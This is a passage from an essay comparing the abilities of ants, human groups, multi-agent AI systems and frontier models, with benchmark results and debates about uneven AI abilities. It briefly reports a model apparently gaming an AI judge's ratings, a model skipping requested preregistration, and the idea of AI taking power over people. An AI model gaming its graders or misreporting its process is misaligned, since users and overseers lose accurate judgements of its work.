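The silent groups' failure might suggest that people make poor group decisions without speech. *Best-of-n decision making by human groups* (Coucke, Dorigo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task based on how ants and bees choose a nest. Groups of seven to ten people steered identical vehicles around a virtual arena and had 100 seconds to gather on the largest of four circular sites. They could see one another's vehicles move but had no other way to communicate.

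The groups agreed on a site in 469 of 554 trials and chose the right one in 412, or 74% of all trials. They did worst when they had to drive up to a site to see its size and the sites differed only slightly. Their success rate was then only a little above the 25% expected from choosing at random.

In some trials, two members of the group saw an arrow above the correct site. The others didn't know that anyone had extra information. These groups succeeded 98% of the time, partly because the informed members were less inclined to follow the crowd. They played much the same role as an ant that has just grabbed a load and knows where the nest is.

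Silence alone therefore doesn't make human groups perform badly. People could see a difference between the virtual sites, so the majority opinion was usually a good guide, whereas the popular move in the T-shaped puzzle was usually wrong. However, Coucke and colleagues were studying how people reach agreement, and we can't tell from their success rates whether a group would have done better than one person choosing alone.

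Ants can also appear to plan ahead. When longhorn crazy ants carry a large piece of food, some of them remove small stones from the path before the load arrives. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025) studied this in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* by surrounding food with small beads. The ants cleared 259 beads in four experiments with a single large piece of food, but only 12 in six experiments with a pile of crumbs that individual ants could carry.

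Clearing beads from a path helps ants move large loads. A large load took about 13 seconds to pass through an empty narrow corridor and about 182 seconds when the corridor was full of beads that the ants had to clear first. An ant carrying a crumb by itself took one second without beads and two seconds with them.

Fresh scent marks trigger the ants to clear beads, though an observer might conclude that the ants realise the load is coming and will need a clear path. The researchers looked at 155 encounters between an ant and a bead, 72 of which ended with the ant clearing it. One researcher checked the video for fresh scent marks nearby without knowing what the ant did next. Ants that had never come across the food cleared beads when they met these marks, and so did ants in trials with no large load.

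Each ant needs only a rule such as "near fresh marks, remove small objects". Ants lay more of these marks when they find food that is too big for one of them to carry, so ants following the rule clear a path when one is needed. Fonio and colleagues conclude that the goal exists at the level of the group and that no individual ant has it in mind. An observer who watched the group might credit every ant with foresight, but would not find any planning by testing ants one at a time.

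### Choosing the unit of comparison

These experiments show how much the result depends on the unit of comparison, meaning the entity being scored. One person is far better than one ant at the T-shaped puzzle. The gap between 80 ants and a silent group of people is much smaller, and their results overlap. The two comparisons answer different questions, so neither is the correct one.

The choice becomes harder when the units differ in size. According to PBS, an ant has about 250,000 neurons and a person about 86 billion. Eighty ants therefore have 20 million neurons in total, and a single person has about 4,300 times as many. The ants perform far better per neuron than the people. This may interest an engineer who wants to build cheap robots, but it doesn't mean that the ants are better at the puzzle.

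Laboratory groups are also a poor guide to what whole societies can do. A column in the Butler Eagle points out that people have cooperated well enough to land on the Moon. That project depended on written records, specialised training, management and decades of earlier research. The 26 people pulling a T-shaped object through a maze had none of these, and Giancotti notes that they had no pen and paper, no computers and no chance to take a day to think it over. Their performance is mainly evidence about people who have to coordinate on the spot.

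An ant colony also does more than carry food. Army ants build bridges with their own bodies, and PBS describes four simple rules that are nearly enough to produce them, such as that an ant freezes when another steps on it. Colonies also fail in ways a single ant could not. Ants that lose the main trail may follow one another in a circle until they die. A full ability profile for a colony would have to include both its collective abilities and its collective failures.

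Moving from individuals to groups can therefore greatly change some entries in a profile and leave others unchanged. A society can build a spacecraft, which no person could do alone, but it can't catch a ball any better than its best player. Anyone who ranks one kind of being above another has to specify how many of each are working together and how they communicate.

### Groups of AI agents

AI systems make this choice even harder, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. But a thousand copies may not be much better than one. In the voting example, seven people who each had a 60% chance of being right had a 71% chance as a group because they made different mistakes. Copies of one model have had the same training and may all make the same mistake, and then their vote is no more reliable than a single answer. Ants are also similar to one another, but they succeed in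 the maze because of how they pull on a shared load, which doesn't depend on their having different opinions.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured when groups of AI agents do better than one. An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as searching the web or running a program. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In the first, the agents worked independently and a final step combined their results. In the second, a central agent assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents discussed the task as equals. The fourth combined a central agent with discussion. They tested 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement, and allowed single agents and groups the same amount of computation.

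The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, groups with a central agent did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of group did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. Using a group also tended to help little or do harm when a single agent could already complete more than about 45% of a task.

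How the agents communicated also mattered. By Kim and colleagues' measure, errors multiplied 17-fold when agents worked independently and about fourfold when a central agent checked their work. This partly resembles the human groups in the maze, which did better when people could correct one another before acting. But communication uses up part of the budget, and on step-by-step tasks it hurt the agents' performance more than it helped. Discussion likewise took up the talking groups' time.

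Groups can look more capable than individuals because they use more resources. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a lead agent with several helpers did 90% better than a single agent on the company's own test of research tasks. It also reports that such groups use about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about four times as much. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using nearly four times as much text. A customer who cares only about the answer may be happy to pay for this, but the result is weaker evidence that cooperation itself makes the agents more capable.

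These results all come from 2025 models. Better models may coordinate better, which would favour groups, but they will also complete more tasks alone, and Kim and colleagues' finding implies that groups would then add less. The number of copies does not measure ability, so a comparison with people should state how much computation the AI side used as well as how many copies it ran.

### Two opposite arguments from ants

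Some writers on AI cite cases where ants outperform people as evidence that minds don't form a ranking with humans at the top. Others assume that humans are far above ants and use this gap to describe how far above humans a future AI might be.

The puzzle is weaker evidence against a single scale than its fame suggests. People did better on average, so someone who ranks humans above ants can accept every result. These ants are also unusually good at this kind of task. According to the Weizmann Institute, only about 1% of the roughly 15,000 ant species cooperate to carry heavy loads, and the researchers chose one that does. The nutcracker's memory for buried seeds is a better example of an animal ability that doesn't fit a single scale.

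The experiment is evidence against the common shortcut of ranking groups by the intelligence of their members. One person easily beats one ant, but the human lead shrank in silent groups, although the individual result alone would suggest a larger lead. The same shortcut fails for AI agents, because a model that does well alone may do worse as part of a team.

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version of the opposite argument, most fully in *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018). He imagined someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but goes ahead even though the project will flood an anthill. He argued that a very capable AI could be dangerous without malice if its goals conflicted with ours.

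This argument doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. People can flood the anthill because they can build dams and ants can't stop them, however well ants may move a T-shaped load. An AI system could have the same kind of advantage over people while still being worse than them at some things. The analogy explains why such an advantage would be dangerous, but any reason to expect AI to gain one has to come from evidence about AI.

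The analogy can also be taken too far, as in the common claim that a superintelligent AI would have no more reason to trade with people than people have to trade with ants. The AI researcher Katja Grace disputes this in *We don't trade with ants* (2023), arguing that ants could do plenty of useful things for us, such as cleaning places that people can't reach, and that we would gladly pay them in food. She argues that we don't trade with them because we can't explain what we want or make an agreement with them. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so this obstacle would not apply.

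Grace's reply shows why a large gap in overall ability doesn't settle how two kinds of being will treat each other. Language matters more for trade than most other differences between humans and ants, but its role wouldn't be visible in a single score. Language alone doesn't make trade worthwhile, though. An AI system that could build machines to do our work more cheaply, or could simply take what it wanted, might have little reason to bargain with us even though it understood us.

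## Where AI systems now stand above and below humans

In 2026, some AI systems did better than almost anyone at advanced mathematics, yet a leading model misread about half the clocks in a test. Researchers call this jaggedness, meaning that an AI system's abilities are uneven compared with the human pattern, and it can be very good at one task and very bad at a closely related one. The table combines results published in 2026 from different systems, so no single model has exactly this profile of abilities.

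| Task | Date | Best or most recent result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics problems | September | 97.6% | No human score |
| Persuasion | June | Nearly three times as effective at raising donations | Professional canvassers |
| Unfamiliar puzzle games | November | 100% or 70.3%, depending on the set-up | Median of the people who completed each level |
| Everyday computer tasks | September | 72.6% | No human score |
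| Professional projects using mixed files | November | 56.6% of the harder criteria | No human score |
| Original AI research | July | Experts rejected both results | The experts had studied the same questions |
| Robotics | November | 41% | No human score |
| Reading analogue clocks | April | About 50% | A skill that children learn early |

Only the rows on persuasion and puzzle games compare AI with measured human performance. The other rows show only how far a system is from full marks.

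### Mathematics and persuasion

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, and its problems are at research level. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI corrected the problems in between, so the two tests weren't identical, but the corrections can't account for most of a rise that large.

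The problems come from many specialised fields, so a single mathematician would probably score far below Astra on the whole set, though a team with one expert for each problem might match it. Solving a previously unsolved problem is better evidence that a model surpasses the best humans. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this with the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing question about networks. In both cases someone else had posed the problems, so neither shows whether a model can choose problems worth solving.

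In persuasion, AI has been compared with an unusually strong human baseline. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations were real money, which is harder to get from people than a statement of agreement.

### Computer work, research and physical tasks

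AI systems are less dependable when a task takes many steps. On a test that imitates common computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%, according to Infobae's *El récord de GPT-6 Astra en ARC-AGI-3 dependió de un ajuste clave* (2026), which cites OpenAI's figures. Astra took about 47% less time. Office workers make mistakes too, so these scores alone don't show that people would do better.

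Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent test (MKA) has longer tasks. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* describes 200 projects, based on the work of 83 professions, that would each take an experienced specialist three to eight hours. In one project, the system receives floor plans, cross-sections and exterior drawings of a building and has to find places where the doors and windows don't match. It then has to prepare a presentation with the evidence.

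In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest MKA score at 56.6%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 54.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 53%, but the differences were too small to be statistically conclusive. Each score is the weighted share of the harder criteria that a system met. It doesn't show how the system compares with people, because a specialist marked by the same rules might not get 100% either. It also doesn't show how many projects the system completed without error. A report that meets nine out of ten criteria may still be useless if the tenth was to notice that a staircase leads nowhere.

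AI agents have also done poorly at original research, though the evidence comes from very few cases. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Both models are older than Astra and Fable 5.2.

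AI systems' physical skill is improving from a low level. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, up from a previous best of 20%.

Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) reports that a leading model could solve graduate-level physics problems but read analogue clocks correctly about half the time. The clock result comes from Stanford University's AI Index, published in April 2026. Reading a clock requires finding the hands, telling them apart, estimating both angles and combining them into a time. In a University of Edinburgh study, AI systems got the position of the hands right in less than a quarter of tests. Models released since April may well do better, because their scores on other visual tasks have risen quickly.

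### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November

The clearest record of a gap closing comes from ARC-AGI-3, the third set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to find out by experimenting what each action does and what counts as winning. The games contain no words or numbers, so they require little knowledge beyond basic ideas about objects, shapes and motion.

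A system's score depends on how many actions it needs. If people who completed a level took a median of h actions and the AI system took a, its score for that level is

(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. A system that takes 20 actions where people took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, because early ones are easy enough to pass partly by luck.

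| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Provider's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

New models made no progress at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives those two spring releases 0.43% and 0.18%, both below the score from March. After the rise to 7.8%, Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that AI would be near full marks by the end of the year if the trend continued. Within weeks, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported Astra's two scores in September, and thezvi gives the scores for its successor.

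### How much the set-up decides

Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games because the harnesses were different. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and a test. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses a long history instead of relying on those notes.

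In July, OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model therefore had to work out much of the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Astra's score depended more on the harness than on how much it reasoned before each move. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than its best result in the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

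ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because it gives every developer's model the same interface. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether even the official tests treated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models equally. For comparing models with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer in one important respect, because it lets a model remember why it made its last move, as a person playing the game does.

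A harness can also contribute too much to a model's score. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one for a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that scores achieved with software designed around particular games partly measure the designers' intelligence. Preserving a model's own reasoning is different because it gives the model no advice about how to play.

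### What "humans solve 100%" means

Humans can collectively solve all of ARC-AGI-3, but not everyone can solve every game. The ARC Prize Foundation kept a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed every level. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten players solved the easiest, but only two of 14 solved one of the hardest. Overall, players solved the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

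OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on these games by the official formula. Alberto's statement that people reliably score above 90% is hard to reconcile with either figure. Astra's scores come from the private games, which are harder for both people and AI. So even its 62.7% in the Standard harness was probably above an average person's score, though far below the 100% usually quoted for humans.

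momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a forum post, objects that the scoring guarantees a high human score and heavily penalises anything below it. The complaint is partly justified. The baseline for each level uses only the people who completed it, and squaring makes moderate inefficiency look like near-total failure. But the formula can't explain away the scores from spring. A system that completed every level with four times as many actions as people would have scored about 6%, so models that scored below 1% were failing at most levels.

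By September, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter harness, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in their actions even after AI could solve the games. People were still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the human testers received about $13 per attempt before bonuses. By November, the cost had fallen to about $75 a game for GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect run.

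### How long a gap lasts

The first ARC puzzles, released in 2019, remained difficult for AI until 2024. The second set came out in March 2025, and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on it 16 months later. On the third set, the top score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months, or to 99.9% with the provider's set-up. So a human advantage measured in early 2026 is poor evidence that humans still lead in late 2026, unless someone has tested newer models.

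Not every model made the same progress. In ARC Prize's *Results*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, tested in October, scored 94.5% on the first set and 78.1% on the second, but only 5.81% on the third. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% on the third. The claim that AI now plays unfamiliar games as well as people applies only to a few leading models.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, which would make the improvement less general than it looks. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened with the first two sets, whether or not developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard number for each colour, although its instructions didn't include this numbering. The foundation made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones to reduce this problem. Astra's notes are also some evidence of real problem-solving. While playing, it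 invented a compact notation and used it to record the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and its plans.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most work outside a test lacks.

### Taste and judgement

Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, tried Claude Fable 5.2 on more open-ended work before its release in November 2026. In the newsletter One Useful Thing, he defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. He says Fable is "almost" there, and that its performance is still uneven, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts.

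In one trial, Mollick asked Fable to recreate the poet W. H. Auden's notoriously demanding 1941 literature course. Fable built a website covering 35 major works, with notes from Auden's own writings. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months, and he found no major errors when he checked it. The first version was accurate but joyless, though he had asked for something fun. The next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable also explained the rhythm of poems without consulting what Auden had written about them. It could correct each fault within minutes of being told, but it found none of them itself.

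The same weakness appeared when Mollick asked for an original research paper. Fable chose a question about the cost of registering a company, found public data and estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the work was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but not publishable as it stood. The paper was 182 pages long because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked Fable to register its methods in advance, but it didn't, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

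These are one person's impressions from a handful of tasks, and nobody had fully checked the paper's findings. Mollick says some of the faults may have come from his own vague instructions, though a human expert can often guess what a vague request is for. In a business trial, Fable produced a plan that would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of business students, but he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

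GPT-6.2 Astra drew related complaints the same month. thezvi describes it as having very high intelligence and "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. Most of the reactions thezvi collects are negative, though several people who use the model for mathematics are enthusiastic. These reports are informal, but they describe a weakness that a test with one correct answer per question would miss.

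### Moravec's paradox and training data

The oldest explanation for this kind of unevenness is Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving. He argued that perception and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to us even though they require a great deal of computation. Abstract reasoning evolved more recently, and people find it hard partly because they aren't well adapted to it.

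The paradox fits the contrast between Tier 4 mathematics and robotics, but not conversation, which also comes easily to people and is now among the things AI does best. AI is probably better at conversation than at robotics because it has more examples to learn from. The internet holds an enormous amount of human writing but far fewer detailed records of what hands feel and do.

Training data can also explain failures within a single skill, such as reading clocks. Photographs of clocks on the internet tend to show the same few times, such as ten past ten. Exame reports that a model trained on them may memorise common patterns instead of learning how the hands work. Researchers from China and Spain found that models did especially badly when the dial or the hands had an unusual design.

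Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, demonstrates the effect with a model small enough to examine fully. The 15 puzzle has 15 numbered tiles on a four-by-four board, and the player slides them into the empty square until they are in order. A program solved a million random boards, and Bhatia turned each solution into a "sentence" that lists the starting board and the tile moved at each step, and ends with a full stop. Bhatia then trained a small language model to predict the next symbol in these sentences.

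The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, 2,996 of them with exactly the same moves as the program. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from being solved, it made a few unnecessary moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

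The cause was the choice of training boards. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would contain about 0.3 such boards on average, and quite possibly none. The training data included the last move of a solution a million times, but always after a long series of other moves. It almost certainly included no sentence that began with a nearly finished board.

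Easy boards were unfamiliar to this model, whereas a child learning the puzzle starts with boards that need only a move or two. The failure looks absurd to us because we assume that anyone who can solve a hard board can solve an easy one. If the explanation is right, adding easy boards to the training data should fix the fault. Failures of large models may have other causes, since those models train on far more varied material and receive several further kinds of training.

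### Rewards and bodily experience

One of those further kinds of training helps explain why AI systems are strong in mathematics. After a model has learned to predict text, developers can give it problems and reward successful attempts. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as with a calculation or a program. *ARC-AGI-3* states that current reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and the field offers exact feedback on what is correct.

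Developers have no comparable check for whether a website is joyless or a paper is too long. Mollick's 182-page paper seems to come from a system that treats every criticism as a fault to fix and has no way to assess the paper as a whole. Developers can use another AI model as the judge, but the resulting system may only be good at earning that model's high ratings. thezvi suspects this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra.

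The boundary depends partly on how much effort people put into making work gradable. MKA breaks professional judgement into detailed criteria, and in a trial on 50 of its projects, an automatic grader agreed with human specialists on 96.2% of individual judgements. Developers could use criteria like these to train AI systems as well as test them. Persuasion has no correct answer either, but researchers can easily count how many people change their minds or donate.

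The last proposed cause is that AI models lack bodies. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell argues that people learn by acting on the world out of curiosity, and they care about the consequences, while language models learn by passively predicting text. The essay also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence.

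ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against the strongest form of this view, because its games require a player to explore and experiment, and the best models now do so efficiently without a body. But the games take place in a very simple world, a grid of coloured cells, so they don't show whether a model could learn from descriptions alone how hard to grip a wet glass.

### Lasting limits or temporary faults

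Mitchell suggests that jaggedness comes from intrinsic limits of language models, and notes that strange failures have persisted as the models have improved. She cites a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In a problem about how many kiwis someone had picked over three days, they mentioned that five were smaller than average. All the models in the 2025 results did substantially worse with such details. Mitchell also quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

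Many individual failures have since gone away. The best models went from failing nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 to completing it, and Mollick no longer considers simple errors the main problem. Within a year, it was clear that those failures were not permanent limits of language models. Developers train Astra and Fable with rewards and add software that preserves their reasoning, so they are more than plain language models, but Mitchell's essay describes current chatbots in the same way.

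These repairs don't fully answer Mitchell, whose claim is about how models generalise. If developers have to find each weakness and collect new training data for it, they could fix every known failure while the models still generalised worse than people. Better evidence of generalisation would be weaknesses that disappeared without anyone working on them. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing this, because its private games are new to the models, but outsiders can't tell how much developers had prepared for such games.

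Weaknesses that seemed fixed can also return in later models. thezvi writes that people thought models had stopped misunderstanding what users want until GPT-6.2 Astra brought the problem back. A new model may therefore be worse than an older one at some tasks even when its benchmark scores are higher, so strengths and weaknesses have to be measured again for each release.

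## Whether uneven abilities mean AI will not surpass humans everywhere

AI could surpass humans everywhere even if intelligence can't be ranked on one scale, because it would only have to do better than humans at each task. Some people find AI's unevenness reassuring and argue that AI will not surpass humans everywhere, since AI and human abilities differ in kind and intelligence is not one scale. There is good evidence for both premises, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

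AI could also overtake people at everything and still have very uneven abilities. Suppose a system translates as well as a professional translator but a thousand times as fast, and lays bricks only 5% faster than a bricklayer. Its abilities would be extremely uneven by human standards, but it would still outperform people at both tasks. A commenter on *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* makes the same point by asking how long it will be before AI is vastly better than human experts at one task and "merely far above them" at another.

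The argument therefore also needs the premise that some human strengths will last. These must be strengths at work people want done, not at tasks invented to reward whatever a human would do. The premise also needs a time frame, because an advantage that lasts ten years matters a great deal to someone choosing a career but doesn't show that AI will never catch up.

Rejecting the idea that all minds can be ranked on one scale removes one reason to expect AI to surpass humans at everything. If there were such a scale, a system that outdid the best mathematicians should also outdo everyone at folding laundry. If no such scale exists, success in mathematics is weak evidence about laundry, and whether AI will surpass humans everywhere depends on what limits it at each kind of task.

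### Different architectures

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect humans to keep some strengths for as long as human and AI architectures differ. They think limits in architecture, data and optimisation make AI systems very unlikely to replicate every human capacity. Their examples of human strengths include making sense of everyday scenes and skilled work with the hands.

A difference in design explains why two systems are good at different things, but it doesn't guarantee that each will be best at something. A pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, and people can't beat it at any kind of long multiplication. AI also doesn't need to replicate a human capacity to outperform it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this for image classifiers, which can match people's labels by a very different process.

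Some advantages of design do last, however. Aircraft have been faster than birds for about a century, but no aircraft can live on seeds or heal a damaged wing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's forecast, which they present only as likely, is plausible for the same reason. But they don't show that the limits they name are permanent. For example, the shortage of data about what hands feel and do could end if companies put enough robots to work and recorded the results.

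*The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, considers a stronger version of this view. It pictures an AI system's abilities as a star, with long points where the system is strong and deep valleys where it is weak. In this picture, better models have longer points, but their valleys hardly fill in. The essay argues that this is because much of what skilled workers know is unwritten, and because developers can't automatically reward success at a task when no one can check the result. Its examples of valleys included the second and third ARC-AGI puzzle sets, but leading models scored highly on both within a year.

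Even if the valleys in AI's star remain, AI could still surpass people at everything. The essay points out that human abilities form a star too, with strengths such as reading faces and weaknesses such as judging probabilities. A large star can completely cover a small one if the bottom of each valley lies further from the centre than the small star reaches in that direction. The shape of AI's abilities therefore can't show whether AI will surpass humans everywhere without evidence of how well it does at its weakest tasks compared with people.

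### LeCun's case for specialisation

Yann LeCun objects to the idea of human-level general intelligence for a different reason. He argues that humans don't have general intelligence either. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a public dispute about this in December 2025. On a podcast, LeCun said that people seem general to themselves but are highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't remember enough of the possible continuations.

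Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. He used "general" to mean that a system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks both human brains and large AI models come close to this. He was also more impressed that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 than troubled that they play chess imperfectly.

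LeCun answered at greater length in a paper he co-wrote, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). It argues that even if a brain could learn anything with unlimited time and memory, real brains have neither and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Much of the dispute is about the word "general", which Hassabis applies to what a brain could learn in principle and LeCun to what it can learn in practice.

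The paper then argues that AI should specialise too. A developer has limited computing power, and spreading it over more tasks leaves less for each. Training one model on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, but it can also cause negative transfer, in which learning one task makes the model worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to show what concentrating on one problem can achieve. They doubt that a system that had to fold both proteins and laundry could match a specialist at either. Some large models seem to be exceptions because they handle many tasks well, but they often send different inputs to different specialised parts of the network.

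None of this gives people a lasting advantage. Like Kelly's argument from trade-offs, the paper's argument shows only that specialised AI may beat general AI. If one system predicts protein structures better than any human and another folds laundry better, AI as a whole is ahead at both tasks, even though neither system is. The paper proposes aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which it defines as AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks they can't do. An AI researcher who accepted the whole argument would aim to remove human advantages by building specialised systems for one task after another.

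People have limited resources too. Suppose that skill at a task depends only on how much capacity a system gives it. A person who divides 100 units of capacity equally among 20 tasks has 5 units for each. An AI system with 10,000 units could divide them among 500 tasks and have 20 units for each, so it would be better than the person at all 20 tasks despite covering 25 times as many. Real skills don't depend on capacity alone, but the example shows that a trade-off within one system doesn't stop it from surpassing another system that has far less to divide. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a human brain runs on about 20 watts. AI companies can use as much power as they can pay for.

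Another reason LeCun doubts that AI will soon match people is that he thinks language models are the wrong technology. Fortune (2026) reports that he and Hassabis both said in January that such models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, Hassabis still thought in May that AGI was possible within five years, while LeCun maintained that language models lack real intelligence because they can't solve new problems without prior training. If LeCun is right, people may keep some advantages until developers find a better method. He is working on one himself, so his criticism of language models doesn't mean he expects human strengths to last forever.

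### Tasks that people want a human to do

Chess also provides the clearest example of an advantage that no improvement in AI can remove. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for about two decades, but people still follow matches between humans. In 2026, Magnus Carlsen beat Fabiano Caruana 2.5–1.5 to win a world championship in Freestyle, a variant of chess, according to FIDE, the international chess federation. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*, a blog post, argues that those who expected computers to kill the game had misunderstood its purpose. Few people play or watch chess to find the best possible moves.

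Computers can't take Carlsen's title because the rules exclude them, just as marathon rules exclude motorcycles. His title is therefore no evidence that he can do something a computer can't. Nor is the value of a hand-knitted jumper or a visit from a friend, if the recipient values it because a particular person took the trouble. Someone who defines superintelligence by cognitive performance can accept all of these examples without changing their forecast.

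Preferences for human work matter more for the future of work, since people will pay for a human performance even when a machine's would be technically better. But most customers don't mind whether a human prepares their tax returns. Preferences can also change. A patient who insists on a human doctor today may feel differently if the machine makes half as many mistakes. Being preferred as a human is probably the most durable kind of human advantage, but it covers only some jobs and depends on what other people want.

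### The comparison with chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would be extremely dangerous, agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they also grant that AI progress may hit bottlenecks and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they argue that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans still far outdo chimpanzees. AI could have limits too and still leave humans as far behind. They see no reason for those limits to fall close to the human level, especially since biological brains have constraints that AI doesn't.

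This is a strong reply to the view that minds are roughly equal because intelligence has many dimensions. It does less to show that AI will be better at everything, because humans are not better than chimpanzees at everything. One commenter on the post about intelligence graphs points out that even an athletic person who was good at swinging through trees would probably be worse than a chimpanzee at the judgement it requires, such as choosing a route and knowing which branches to avoid. Bats are better than unaided people at finding their way by echoes. If AI surpassed humans in the way humans surpass chimpanzees, people would probably keep a few strengths of this kind.

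Chimpanzees climb better than humans, but humans control what happens to their forests. This suggests that any lasting human strengths might not be worth much.

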